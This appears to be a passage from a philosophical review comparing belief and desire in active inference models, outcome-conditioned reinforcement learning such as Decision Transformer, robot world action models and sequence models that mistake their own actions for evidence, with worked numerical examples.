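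Junker and colleagues describe an agent who likes seeing red and dislikes seeing blue. Suppose C gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. From A and B, the agent forecasts that going to the left room would show her red with a probability of 0.05, and going to the right room would show her red with a probability of 0.6. The risk of each policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the preferences, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

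risk = Σ forecast(o) × ln[forecast(o) / C(o)]

Here, *o* stands for an outcome and Σ means adding over all outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Left room: 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.1) = −0.1445 + 2.1387 ≈ 1.99 nats

Right room: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.2433 + 0.5545 ≈ 0.31 nats

If each room has a single colour that the agent can see clearly once inside, there is no ambiguity and these are the full scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of choosing each policy. We take the exponential of each negative score and divide it by the sum of the exponentials:

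P(policy) = exp(−score of policy) / Σ exp(−score)

The exponentials are about 0.14 for the left room and 0.73 for the right, so the agent goes right about 84 per cent of the time. The models can also multiply the scores by a precision for policies. With a precision of 4, she goes right 99.9 per cent of the time. This precision is separate from the precision of sensory evidence, so a strong motive no longer requires the agent to ignore what she sees. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter who can infer that cake would satisfy some of her preferences but still choose the healthier option, because her policy of dieting is very precise. In the optimistic version, she would have to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake.

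### Any utility can look like a probability

It may seem strange to write a preference as a probability. But for any finite list of outcomes with finite utilities, we can do this by taking the exponential of each utility and dividing by the total:

C(o) = exp(utility of o) / Σ exp(utility)

If seeing red has a utility of 2.2 and seeing blue a utility of 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. The difference in log probabilities, ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, is about 2.2, which recovers the difference in utility. Adding the same amount to both utilities doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling both utilities raises the probability of red to about 0.99, so a stronger preference gives a sharper distribution.

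The 0.9 in C therefore shows how much the agent favours red over blue, in numbers that happen to add up to 1. It is not a forecast that she will see red nine times out of ten. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) similarly treat preferences as logarithms of probabilities and hold that expected free energy includes ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

But the two are not always the same. A room that is certain to be red has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while a room that is red with a probability of 0.9 has a risk of zero. If there is no ambiguity, the agent prefers the uncertain room, where she could learn something by looking. If the uncertain room instead has a light that flickers at random and is red nine-tenths of the time, she would learn nothing from watching it. The ambiguity term then adds about 0.33 to that room's score, and she prefers the room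 that is certain to be red, as she would if she cared only about expected utility.

The distribution in C cannot replace the forecast either. Suppose the agent used C to predict what she would see in each room. She would expect red with a probability of 0.9 in both, so the risk would be zero in both and softmax would make her equally likely to choose either room. She would prefer red but not know where to look for it. She also needs the preferences, because the forecasts alone would give her no reason to favour red.

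For the same reason, rewriting utility as probability doesn't answer the argument that probabilities add while desirabilities average. The weights for the averaging still have to come from the forecast.

### Is a preferred outcome a desire?

Friston and others often describe preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston presents an agent's preference for a course of action as simply a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. If this is literally true, the preference version is as anti-Humean as the optimistic one.

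Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in Bayesian work is a technical term for a probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. They argue that preferred outcomes function as desires because the agent uses them as a benchmark for choosing policies, and because they don't depend on what she believes about how the world works.

Their red-and-blue agent explores and finds only blue, so she updates A and comes to expect blue everywhere. Her preferences in C stay the same, so she still wants red. The evidence test gives the Humean result, because contrary observations change her forecast but not her preference.

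The value test does too. Suppose we swap the numbers in C, so that it gives red 0.1 and blue 0.9, and leave A and B unchanged. The agent's forecasts for the two rooms stay the same, but the left room now has a risk of about 0.02 and the right room about 0.75, so she should usually go left.

The model passes both tests because the modellers put the preferences in a separate table and gave the agent no rule for changing them when she sees blue, so its results are not strong evidence about people. We would still need experiments such as outcome devaluation to find out whether a brain works this way. But Junker and colleagues claim only that predictive minds *can* be Humean, and the model is enough to show that.

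C isn't the only thing that moves the agent, which is a more awkward point for Humeans. If we give every outcome the same number in C, she has no preference between them, but she still chooses the policies that reduce her uncertainty most. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares active inference with an approach that removes both preferences and goals about gaining information. Agents in that approach act to occupy the widest possible range of future states and actions.

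A Humean could say that these agents have a desire for information or variety, which the modellers have built into the rule for choosing policies. That is reasonable if a desire is whatever plays the right role, since the drive keeps directing the agent's behaviour and persists whatever she observes. But then C doesn't contain all of the agent's desires.

### Preferences that follow experience

Keeping preferences in their own table doesn't guarantee that they can vary independently of beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent first explores and learns what to expect in each place. It then also starts to learn preferences, and comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed most often.

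The agent learns C by essentially the same rule it uses to learn about the world. In both cases, it adds to a count each time it observes something, and the counts determine the probabilities. Suppose it starts with a count of one for red and one for blue, then sees blue 18 times. Blue now has 19 of the 20 counts, so the agent's preference for blue is 0.95.

Junker and colleagues illustrate the result with a visitor to an Italian village with only one restaurant. She can't read the menu, so she orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance, she has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so she starts to order it more often, which adds to the tally. Eventually she concludes that she is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti, and she eats it happily for the rest of her life.

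They find this an unsatisfactory account of how we learn what we like. People get tired of spaghetti, and they can often tell from one bite that something tastes bad. We also don't need repeated experience to dislike pain. The rule can also be harmful. In Sajid and colleagues' own simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to seek out the obstacles.

A defender could say that familiarity makes us like some things, and that we sometimes learn what we value by noticing what we do, as Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest. But a Humean can accept both as *causes* of desire, and objects only to the claim that they are the sole causes.

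Junker and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that, under this rule, preferences and beliefs should change together and converge. Matrix A records what the agent expects to see in each place, while C records what it has seen most often overall. After seeing blue 18 times, the agent could still expect red in the right room and so choose the left one. Its forecast for the right room would then differ from its preference.

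The rule does remove the independence that Lewis had in mind. Two agents who start with the same counts and see the same things must end up wanting the same things. If their initial preferences differ, the difference fades as the observations accumulate. So this model is arranged in nearly the opposite way to a shared code, since it has two vehicles and ties their contents together over time.

Junker and colleagues see a dilemma for predictive processing. If theorists use Bayesian updating for everything, they can't explain how desires change while beliefs stay the same. If they give preferences their own way of changing, perhaps one borrowed from reinforcement learning, they have accepted something like a Humean desire. Most existing models leave the choice open, because they specify the agent's preferences (C) in advance and don't explain how the agent acquired them.

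### Does the free energy principle rule out desires?

An opponent might reply that a more general principle, Friston's free energy principle, has already eliminated desires. According to this principle, anything that persists will at least appear to predict its exchange with its environment. A living thing must stay within certain limits, such as a narrow range of body temperatures, and states outside them are "surprising" in a technical sense. Organisms cannot calculate this surprise directly, so they minimise an upper limit on it, called variational free energy. Some theorists, at times including Friston, infer that there are really no goals, rewards or desires, a view known as the "desert landscape".

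Junker and colleagues argue that this depends on how we read the principle. If it describes the mechanism by which things persist, and every such mechanism excludes desires, the desert landscape follows. If it says only that we can describe such things *as if* they minimised free energy, it applies to rocks, oil drops and people, so we can hardly use it to decide whether a person has separate states for what she expects and what she wants. Junker and colleagues also distinguish variational free energy, which concerns past and present observations, from expected free energy, which concerns the future results of policies. Someone can accept the model with A, B and C without accepting the general principle.

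Junker and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer as partly supporting their view (this Smith is not the one who argued against besires). Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer identify terms in the expected free energy formula that play the role that desires play in everyday psychology, and they conclude that the free energy principle is compatible with people having desires. Junker and colleagues are more interested in scientific theories of action and in how preferences change. How preferences change is important because a term may look like a desire in the formula and still follow the agent's observations as closely as a belief would.

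*Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* separates everyday talk from science differently, arguing that scientists could revise their concepts of belief and desire without everyone else having to give up the words. That would suit Clark, but a Humean wants to know whether the science should distinguish belief from desire.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, stay closer to the optimistic version. They call the predictions that the brain prioritises "first priors", and they argue that feelings help determine how much precision each prediction gets as circumstances change. An agent therefore tends to experience her surroundings as offering inviting possibilities for action. A hungry person, presumably, sees a bakery as a place to go into.

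This is a plausible account of what desire is like, and it gives a fuller answer to Shea's question about why some predictions move us. But it also gives feelings much of the role that Humeans assign to desire. Suppose someone loses her appetite for cake, so the prediction of eating it loses precision, but she remains just as sure that the bakery sells it. Then her feelings have changed how strongly the prediction influences her actions without changing what she expects to find there. Kiverstein and colleagues could still call all of this prediction, but the value test would have separated the two roles.

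More recent models in this tradition usually treat beliefs and preferences as separate parts that can influence each other. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) proposes that agents also have preferences about their own beliefs, and it extends C to include them. In this model, an agent who receives new evidence weighs how much she would like to hold a belief against a penalty for moving away from her earlier beliefs. A parent might be slow to accept that his son is a thief, for example, partly because he would hate to believe it. His wish distorts his belief, as in the optimistic version, but the model has separate terms for the wish and the earlier belief, so we could in principle change how much he minds without changing the evidence or what he believed before.

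Wilson and colleagues go further and state that active inference "explicitly preserves" the Humean structure. For them, beliefs are the agent's current probabilities for hidden states, and desires are its prior preferences over observations, so an agent can believe it is in one state while wanting an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Friston, a co-author, had written with Van de Cruys and Clark in 2020 that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". The two papers have different co-authors and emphasise different models, so he may not have changed his mind. Also in 2020, Yon and colleagues had suggested that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction between belief and desire, and had complained that nobody was taking this step.

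Wilson and colleagues also argue that, as artificial agents get better at seeking information for themselves, people who want to control them will have to rely less on external constraints and more on adjusting the agents' prior preferences. This assumes that we can change an agent's preferences without damaging what it knows, and that the new preferences will last. If an agent learned its preferences in the way Sajid and colleagues describe, the new preferences would last only as long as its experience agreed with them.

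## Generative models conditioned on an outcome: one distribution as predictor and policy

In active inference, preferences are stored in a separate table, even if the agent fills it from experience. Some machine-learning systems have no such table. They learn which actions went with which outcomes from records of past behaviour. A user enters the outcome she wants as though it had already happened, and the system works out what someone who ended up with that outcome would probably have done, then does it.

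### Working backwards from an outcome

Suppose the records cover thousands of occasions on which someone sat at the two keys. Each record gives the situation, the key she pressed and the tone that followed. A generative model of these records learns a joint distribution over all three. Conditioning it on the situation and the action gives a forecast of the tone, and conditioning it on the situation alone gives her habits, or how often she presses each key. Conditioning it on the situation and the tone gives the probability that she pressed each key, by Bayes' rule:

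p(action | situation, outcome) ∝ p(action | situation) × p(outcome | situation, action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. The first factor on the right is habit. The second is effectiveness, which is how likely the action is to produce the outcome. A Humean's beliefs about means are beliefs about effectiveness. To use the formula as a policy, we fill in the tone we want to hear and sample a key from the result.

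A system doesn't need to store the two factors separately. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* that a model trained only to predict actions from situations and outcomes would, with unlimited data, learn exactly this product, which they describe as the recorded behaviour with new weights. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for continuous outcomes, including those made up of several scores.

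The habit factor can matter more than one might expect. Suppose the right key produces the high tone with a probability of 0.9 and the left key with a probability of 0.6, but the person in the records pressed the right key only 10 per cent of the time. If we ask for the high tone:

Right key: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Left key: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Dividing by the total of 0.63 gives the right key a probability of 0.14 and the left key 0.86. The model therefore mostly presses the less effective key, and gets the high tone about 64 per cent of the time. The rate in the records is 63 per cent, and always pressing the right key would give 90 per cent.

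0.86 is the correct probability that she pressed the left key, and someone who heard the high tone from the next room should make the same guess. The problem comes from using that probability to decide which key to press now.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which habit and effectiveness cancel out. One key works with probability 0.9, but the person pressed it only 10% of the time. The other works with probability 0.1, and the person pressed it 90% of the time. Multiplying how often each key was pressed by how often it works gives 0.09 for both, so a model conditioned on success presses each key half the time and succeeds half the time. Success and failure are the only possible outcomes, so the user can't improve the result by asking for a different outcome.

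### From "desire(t)" to Decision Transformer

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns to act from rewards. Many methods predict how much reward each action will lead to and favour the action with the highest prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making reward an input instead. His network takes the agent's observations and two vectors, *horizon(t)* for the time available and *desire(t)* for the total reward to collect in that time, and outputs an action.

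During training, *desire(t)* holds the reward the agent actually got. If the agent collected 7 points over 20 steps, the training program treats its first action in those steps as a correct response to the command "get 7 points in 20 steps", even if the agent wasn't pursuing that or any other goal. Each pair of moments in a run supplies another such example, so a run of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million.

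*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) implemented the idea and illustrated it with a tiny environment. In the starting state, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point, while another action earns 1 point and ends the episode. The command "1 point in one step" should produce the second action, and "1 point in two steps" should produce the first. In an environment this small, the program can count the matching records. In larger ones, a neural network generalises to commands that were not in its training data.

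In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a transformer, the kind of network that modern language models use to predict the next item in a sequence. Their sequences repeat three items: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come), the state and the action. The network takes all three as input but learns to predict only the action. At the start of an episode, the user sets the return-to-go to the score she wants, and after each step the program subtracts the reward received.

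In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Chen and colleagues trained their model on 1,000 records of random moves, and random moves reach the door only 3.1 per cent of the time. When conditioned on success, the model succeeded in 71.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.4 per cent for a model that imitated all the records. But a model that imitated only the successful records succeeded in 69.9 per cent, so conditioning on success had little advantage over imitating successful records on this task.

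*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021) introduced Trajectory Transformer in the same month. It models the whole sequence, including states and rewards, then uses beam search to extend several candidate futures at once and keep those with the highest predicted total reward. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't count it as an outcome-conditioned method because it plans with what it has learned. A Humean would find this arrangement more familiar, since the network supplies forecasts and the search ranks them.

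*RvS* (2021) unifies many of these methods in one scheme, where the outcome can be either a state to reach or an average reward over some period.

### Asking for 10 points

Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 points or a gamble that gives 10 points with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 point on average. If the user asks for 10 points, the formula gives the gamble a probability of 1 because the sure option never gives 10. This is true however rarely anyone in the records gambled. The model therefore gambles every time and averages 1 point, although the sure option would give it 5.

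Asking for 5, which the agent could reliably get, would have worked here, but asking for a reliably achievable outcome doesn't always work. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes an environment with three options that appear equally often in the records. One always gives 1 point. Another gives 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. If the user asks for exactly 1 point, two thirds of the matching records contain the safe option and one third contain the gamble. A model that reproduces these proportions averages −0.17 points, although it could get 1 point every time by choosing the safe option. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already right.

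Conditioning on the outcome changes the model's forecast as well as its choice of action, because the outcome is evidence about everything that happened, including luck. The 10-point gamble pays out with a probability of 0.1, but it paid out in every record that ends with 10 points. The conditioned forecast is a little like the optimistic predictions in predictive processing.

Paster and colleagues prove a general version of this. Given enough data, a model of this kind reliably reaches a target only if knowing that an episode reached the target wouldn't help predict how the environment responded along the way. This condition always holds in a deterministic environment, because the agent's actions fully determine the environment's responses. They add that most standard benchmarks for these methods are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

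Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a number on the damage. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the requested total can exceed the average total obtained by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, α is the share of recorded episodes that reach the requested total, and H is the number of steps. If ε is zero and some records reach the target, there is no shortfall. But suppose there are 10 steps, one step in a thousand goes astray and a tenth of the records reach the target. The limit is then 0.001 × 12 × 100, or 1.2 points out of a possible 10. It is a worst case, but it shows how quickly small amounts of chance can add up.

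These models also have trouble with stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes. Suppose some episodes show people going from home to a bridge and then getting lost, and others show people going from a farm over the same bridge to the town. Together they contain a route from home to the town, but no single episode shows it, so the model has no example to match when someone at home asks for the town. Methods that estimate the value of each place separately can combine the two halves.

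### Repairs and newer results

Schmidhuber suggested in 2019 that, where chance plays a part, the command should contain an *expected* reward. ESPER, the method Paster and colleagues propose, develops a similar idea. A network first sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, and training penalises it when the clusters help a second network predict what the environment will do next. The clusters can then reflect the agent's actions but not its luck. ESPER labels each episode with its cluster's average score and trains the action model on these labels. In the first example, every gamble would be labelled 1, whether or not it paid out, and every safe choice would be labelled 5. A user who asked for 5 would get the safe option, and no record would match a request for 10.

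ESPER scored 1.0 on the three-option gamble, where the best possible average is 1, compared with −0.02 for ordinary conditioning on scores. It also did better at Connect Four against a partly random opponent (0.99 against 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57). Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness, so we can't infer from the results how much it matters in everyday applications.

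*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists other repairs, including ACT and QDT. ACT conditions on an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average in that situation. QDT relabels the records using values from ordinary reinforcement learning, which helps with stitching. ESPER, ACT and QDT all reintroduce an estimate of an action's average value, although upside-down reinforcement learning was originally appealing because it didn't need one. The two 2022 papers identified problems that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents as fundamental limitations.

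The newest theory is more favourable. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers outcomes that are simply success or failure and proves that exact conditioning on success never makes a policy worse. He also shows how much it helps. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates, weighted by habit, divided by the square of their average. With the two keys, the average is 0.63 and the variance is

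0.1 × (0.9 − 0.63)² + 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.63)² = 0.0081

Dividing by 0.63² gives about 0.02, so conditioning improves the success rate by 2 per cent, from 0.63 to 0.643. Russo describes the method as cautious, and when it fails, the new behaviour hardly differs from the old.

If the model repeatedly acts, keeps the records of its successes and trains on them, the odds of its pressing the right key rise by half each round, because 0.9 is one and a half times 0.6. The probability reaches 0.14 after the first round and 0.56 after the sixth. The model eventually overcomes its habit, provided that it keeps pressing the right key occasionally, but Russo warns that the method doesn't force it to explore.

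His guarantee depends on what counts as success. Conditioning made things much worse in the gamble because "got 10 points" is a poor stand-in for "got as many points as possible". Russo describes a faithful substitute, in which we label each record a success with probability proportional to its score. A score of 10 then always counts as a success, a score of 5 counts half the time and a score of 0 never does. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 and the sure option with probability 0.5. If the records contain both options equally often, the model now chooses the sure 5 points with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Its average score rises from 3 points to about 4.3.

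Designers often count any score above a threshold as a success instead. In a simulation with one reliably good option and 99 volatile, mediocre ones, Russo found that moderately high thresholds worked better than the faithful labels because they distinguished the good option more sharply. With very high thresholds, the method favoured volatile options that occasionally scored very high.

Luck matters less when developers train a language model on the answers it got right, a common practice that Russo treats as another case of conditioning on success. Each new word the model writes is added to the words before it, so the environment adds no randomness.

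### Robots that generate video and actions together

When the outcome is a score, the model forecasts only a number. In some robotics models, the outcome is instead the images the robot's cameras will record. *Unified World Models* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network trained on the current image, the robot's next few actions and the images that follow. The network uses diffusion, which means it learns to remove random noise from data so that it can start from pure noise and gradually produce realistic data.

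Earlier joint models of this type applied the same amount of noise to actions and future images. Zhu and colleagues gave each its own noise level, which the user can set separately. Full noise hides an item from the network, and no noise gives the network the item as a fact. The settings produce four different models from the same weights:

| Mode | Actions | Future images |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | generated | hidden |
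| Video predictor | hidden | generated |
| Forward dynamics (what would this action lead to?) | given | generated |
| Inverse dynamics (which action leads to this?) | generated | given |

The same network can therefore run as a predictor alone or as a policy alone. In inverse mode, it is an outcome-conditioned model that takes a picture as its outcome input.

To test this mode, Zhu and colleagues gave the network future images from recorded expert runs and had it follow them in simulation. It completed two tasks within the expert's time in 65 and 55 per cent of attempts. In policy mode, without the images, the same network managed 47 and 26 per cent, though it almost always succeeded when given much more time. The images therefore guided the robot's movements. But they came from real successful runs, so the test doesn't show how well the network would follow an unrealistic future or one it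 had generated itself.

Learning to predict images also improved the policy. After training on 2,000 varied robot recordings and then on demonstrations of a particular task, the network controlling a real robot stacked bowls in 86 per cent of attempts. A similar network that learned only actions succeeded in 48 per cent. Adding videos without recorded actions to the training raised the first network's success rate to 92 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the large first stage and trained both networks only on the task demonstrations, they performed about equally well.

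In policy mode, the future images stay hidden, so the robot doesn't generate an image of the stacked bowls before it moves. Prediction helped by shaping the weights during training. Similarly, according to *HWAM* (2026), Fast-WAM trains on video but predicts actions from the current view without generating future video. These robots learn a great deal from predicting effects, but unlike an agent in ideomotor theory, they don't anticipate effects when they act.

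It is less clear whether separate noise levels improve performance. PAD, an earlier model with a shared noise level, stacked the bowls in only 8 per cent of attempts, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to how it takes in the current image.

Researchers now call such systems world action models. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes four designs. Some models generate a future video and then derive the actions from it, some pass on only features of the predicted video, some generate video and actions together, and some use video prediction only during training. The first design has a separate translator, which common coding was meant to make unnecessary. In *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for example, a video model takes a goal and produces a visual plan, and a second model turns the plan into movements.

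According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), in a joint model, errors in predicting the future change the weights that produce the actions, whereas a two-stage model passes only its predicted frames to the component that produces actions. The review also warns that visual realism is not associated with physical accuracy among leading video generators. A convincing video of stacked bowls may therefore contain movements that would fail on a real robot.

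*Action Images* (2026) goes further towards a common code. It represents the robot's movements as images from several viewpoints, so perception and action literally share a format, and the network that generates video can also serve as the policy without a separate module for actions.

### What does the outcome slot hold?

Schmidhuber's name for the input, *desire(t)*, suggests a simple Humean reading in which the weights hold the model's beliefs and the outcome slot holds its desire. The value test supports this. A user who is sick of the high tone can enter "low tone" instead, which changes the model's choices but not its weights or the forecasts we could compute from them. If someone swaps the wires, new training will change the weights, but the slot can still contain "high tone".

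Decision Transformer also does something desire-like after a loss. If the user asks for 10 points and the first move loses 3, a forecast of the total should fall. The program instead subtracts −3 from the target, which raises it to 13 points for the remaining steps and keeps the requested total at 10. Srivastava and colleagues found that such losses could push the target higher than was achievable, and they had to cap it. But the subtraction and the cap belong to the program around the network, so it is doubtful that the network itself is holding on to a goal.

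The weights don't fit the reading perfectly either, because they hold habits as well as beliefs, and the standard Decision Transformer mixes the two. In the two-key example, conditioning on the high tone raises the probability of the right key from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowers that of the left key from 0.90 to 0.86. Someone who knew all four numbers could work out that the right key is one and a half times as effective as the left, but not that it works 90 per cent of the time. A model that outputs only actions gives no forecast we could check directly. Chen and colleagues also built a version that has something much more like a belief, since it predicts the return as well, and its estimate of success rose and fell with events during the episode.

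On the other reading, the slot holds a report about the future. In every training example, the slot contained a true statement about what happened next, and the network learned to use it as information. At run time, the user enters a statement that isn't true yet, and the network processes it the same way. A general could similarly tell a historian that the army reached the city, ask which road it took, and then march down that road. The historian can answer using what he knows about roads and armies, without wanting the army to arrive.

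The gamble doesn't help us choose between the readings, because someone who cared only about getting exactly 10 points *should* gamble. The two keys are more informative. A person who wants the high tone, and thinks the right key produces it with probability 0.9 and the left key with probability 0.6, has no reason to press the left key 86 per cent of the time, as the model does. Even if both keys are equally common in the records, which removes the influence of habit, the model still presses the left key 40 per cent of the time (0.6 out of 1.5). We would expect these percentages from someone guessing which key was pressed after a report of the high tone, but they would be strange for someone choosing a key to get that tone.

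As a Humean might point out, people also act out of habit when they want something else. But a strong enough desire can usually overcome a habit, and the slot has no setting for how much the user wants the tone. The slot also doesn't rank the alternatives, as an agent's values do in Lewis's theory. A slot containing "10 points" doesn't show whether 9 points would be better than none. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system whose slot instead contains the rule for calculating rewards. Changing that rule changes what counts as good, so it is closer to a set of values than a target score is.

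The second reading therefore describes the network better. The desire belongs to whoever or whatever fills the slot. Often this is a user, who wants 10 points and uses the network much as the general uses the historian. It can also be another part of the machine. During training, Srivastava and colleagues' program sets targets between the average score of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average. This rule is separate from the network and keeps steering the agent towards higher scores, which is part of what a desire would do. If designers instead copy successful behaviour into a network without an outcome slot, as Schmidhuber also proposes, the network has no input for changing the goal.

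Neither reading gives us a single state that is both a belief and a desire, because on the first reading the belief and the desire are in different places, and on the second the network has no desire of its own.

### Slots and effect codes

Like a generative model conditioned on an outcome, an effect code links outcomes to actions and lets us go from one to the other, so the model and the code are natural to compare in detail.

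Decision Transformer can learn from random moves, just as people in the tone experiments learned from key presses that weren't aimed at either tone. In both cases, an outcome that first happened by accident can later serve as a goal. People seem to be more selective, though, since participants who ignored the tones didn't link them to the key presses, while a training program can use every part of every record.

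The two differ more in how they get from outcome to action. In ideomotor theory, activation runs back along the learned link. An outcome-conditioned model instead learns the probability of each action given the outcome, which depends partly on how often the action was taken. The usual studies can't show which account fits people better, because their participants press both keys about equally often. An experiment could have people press the left key nine times as often as the right during learning, with both keys sometimes producing the high tone but the right key producing it more reliably. If hearing the tone later drew people towards the left key, that would suggest that the brain's link behaves like the Bayes formula, while a pull towards the right key would suggest that it is closer to a belief about means.

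The outcome also has a different source in the machine, where a user or a program enters it. In a person, the code can become active for many reasons, so Hommel needs selection criteria to explain which active codes guide action. A designer doesn't need such criteria, because nothing reaches the outcome slot by accident. These models also have no obvious counterpart to the cue that makes people press for a snack they no longer want, since a user would have to enter the unwanted snack as the target.

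In Hommel's theory, perceived and intended outcomes share feature codes, and Schmidhuber's system comes close to this. In the version with a memory, the program replaces the agent's earlier *desire* inputs with the rewards that the agent actually received. Schmidhuber remarks that the network therefore always acts as if its life so far had been perfect. The same input holds what happened at past steps and what the user wants at the present one, and only its position in the sequence distinguishes them.

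In Unified World Models, forecasts and goals share a representational vehicle. Future images occupy the same place in the network whether the network generates them as a prediction or the user supplies them as a target. The robot's current camera view enters through a separate encoder. The noise setting, a separate number that the user can change, determines whether a picture of stacked bowls is a given target or something the network is still producing.

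That separation is less clear when a model generates the video and the actions together. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes the video in such a model as showing the anticipated behaviour, and the actions as intended to bring it about. The same frames are both a prediction of what the robot will see and a plan for what it should do. This is probably the closest machine parallel to an effect code that is active just before a key press. But the model also receives the task as an instruction in words, and for each short stretch of movement it generates a new video from the current camera images. If someone moves the bowl, the next video can change to match, while the instruction to stack the bowls stays the same.

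## When the same distribution must forecast and act

The robot that stacks bowls gets its goal from an instruction, and Decision Transformer gets its goal from the outcome slot. A system that only continues a sequence has neither an instruction nor an outcome slot. It assigns a probability to each thing that could come next and, when it must act, samples from those probabilities, so the same distribution is both its forecast and its policy.

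A system that uses the same distribution to forecast and to act can draw wrong conclusions about its own actions, because its history doesn't distinguish them from other things it has observed. Developers can also train it to favour outputs that people like, so that the same probabilities reflect both a forecast and a preference.

### When a choice looks like evidence

A hypothetical model learns from records of experts playing a machine with two levers, only one of which pays. Half the time, the paying lever is on the left. The experts know where it is and pull it 95 per cent of the time, but the records contain only their pulls and winnings, not what they knew.

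If the model sees an expert pull left, it should conclude that left probably pays:

P(left pays | expert pulls left) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about which lever pays, so it gives each pull a probability of 0.5 and happens to sample left. If it adds "left" to its history and applies the same formula, its probability that left pays rises to 0.95, although it has gained no information about the machine. If it had sampled right, it would now give the same probability to right paying.

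Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this a self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and the recorded expert always picks the prize. A model that imitates the expert becomes certain that whichever box it picks holds the prize. It makes this error because the location of the prize, a hidden variable, influenced the expert's choice but could not influence the model's.

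Their remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. In causal theory, intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts the link to its usual causes. The model's pull is then equally likely whichever lever pays, so the 0.95 and 0.05 drop out of the formula and the probability stays at 0.5. The model can still learn from what the lever pays out.

Without this correction, the delusion can survive repeated losses. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best arm with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. A loss on arm 3 is three times as likely if another arm is best. But if the model treats its own pick of arm 3 as the expert's, it also counts the pick as evidence, because the expert is six times as likely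 to pick arm 3 when that arm is best. After picking arm 3 and losing, the model therefore raises its probability that arm 3 is best from 0.2 to 0.33. If it treats the pick as an intervention, it correctly lowers that probability to 0.08.

In one simulated run without interventions, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although arm 1 was the best. With interventions, it had largely settled on arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

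Language models can make the same mistake, since they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already produced. The paper opens with an imaginary fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. It accepts the correction that the menu has tacos, but says cheeseburgers are on the menu when the customer asks again.

### Does inference have to mark actions off?

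In cases like the levers, a model that uses one history for both actions and observations has to process them differently, or it will draw false conclusions. Ortega and colleagues see a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command. The copy keeps people from mistaking their own movements for outside events, and may be why we can't tickle ourselves.

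The marking makes no difference if the model's observations already include whatever the expert's choice depended on. If a light came on above the paying lever, the model's own pull would provide no further evidence about the machine, whichever way the model did the calculation. Many real tasks are close to this, because the observations reveal most of what the expert's choice depends on.

Marking also doesn't require separate stores for actions and observations. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model samples an action and an expert then reveals what she would have done. The training penalises the model for having given her action a low probability. A single network can learn to treat actions and observations correctly this way, as long as it can tell who produced each item. But the expert has to be available to comment on the model's choices, and learning the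 same thing from recordings alone was still an open problem.

This does not distinguish belief from desire. A player who wanted to lose would need the same correction as one who wanted to win, because items are marked by what caused them, not by whether anyone wanted them. On Velleman's view, an agent who intends to pull the left lever expects to pull it. She may be as sure of this as if she had watched someone else do it, but she can't draw the same conclusions from it as she could from watching. The Humean still gets some support from this, because even for an agent with no preferences, a state that settles what she does and a state that records what happened have different roles in inference.

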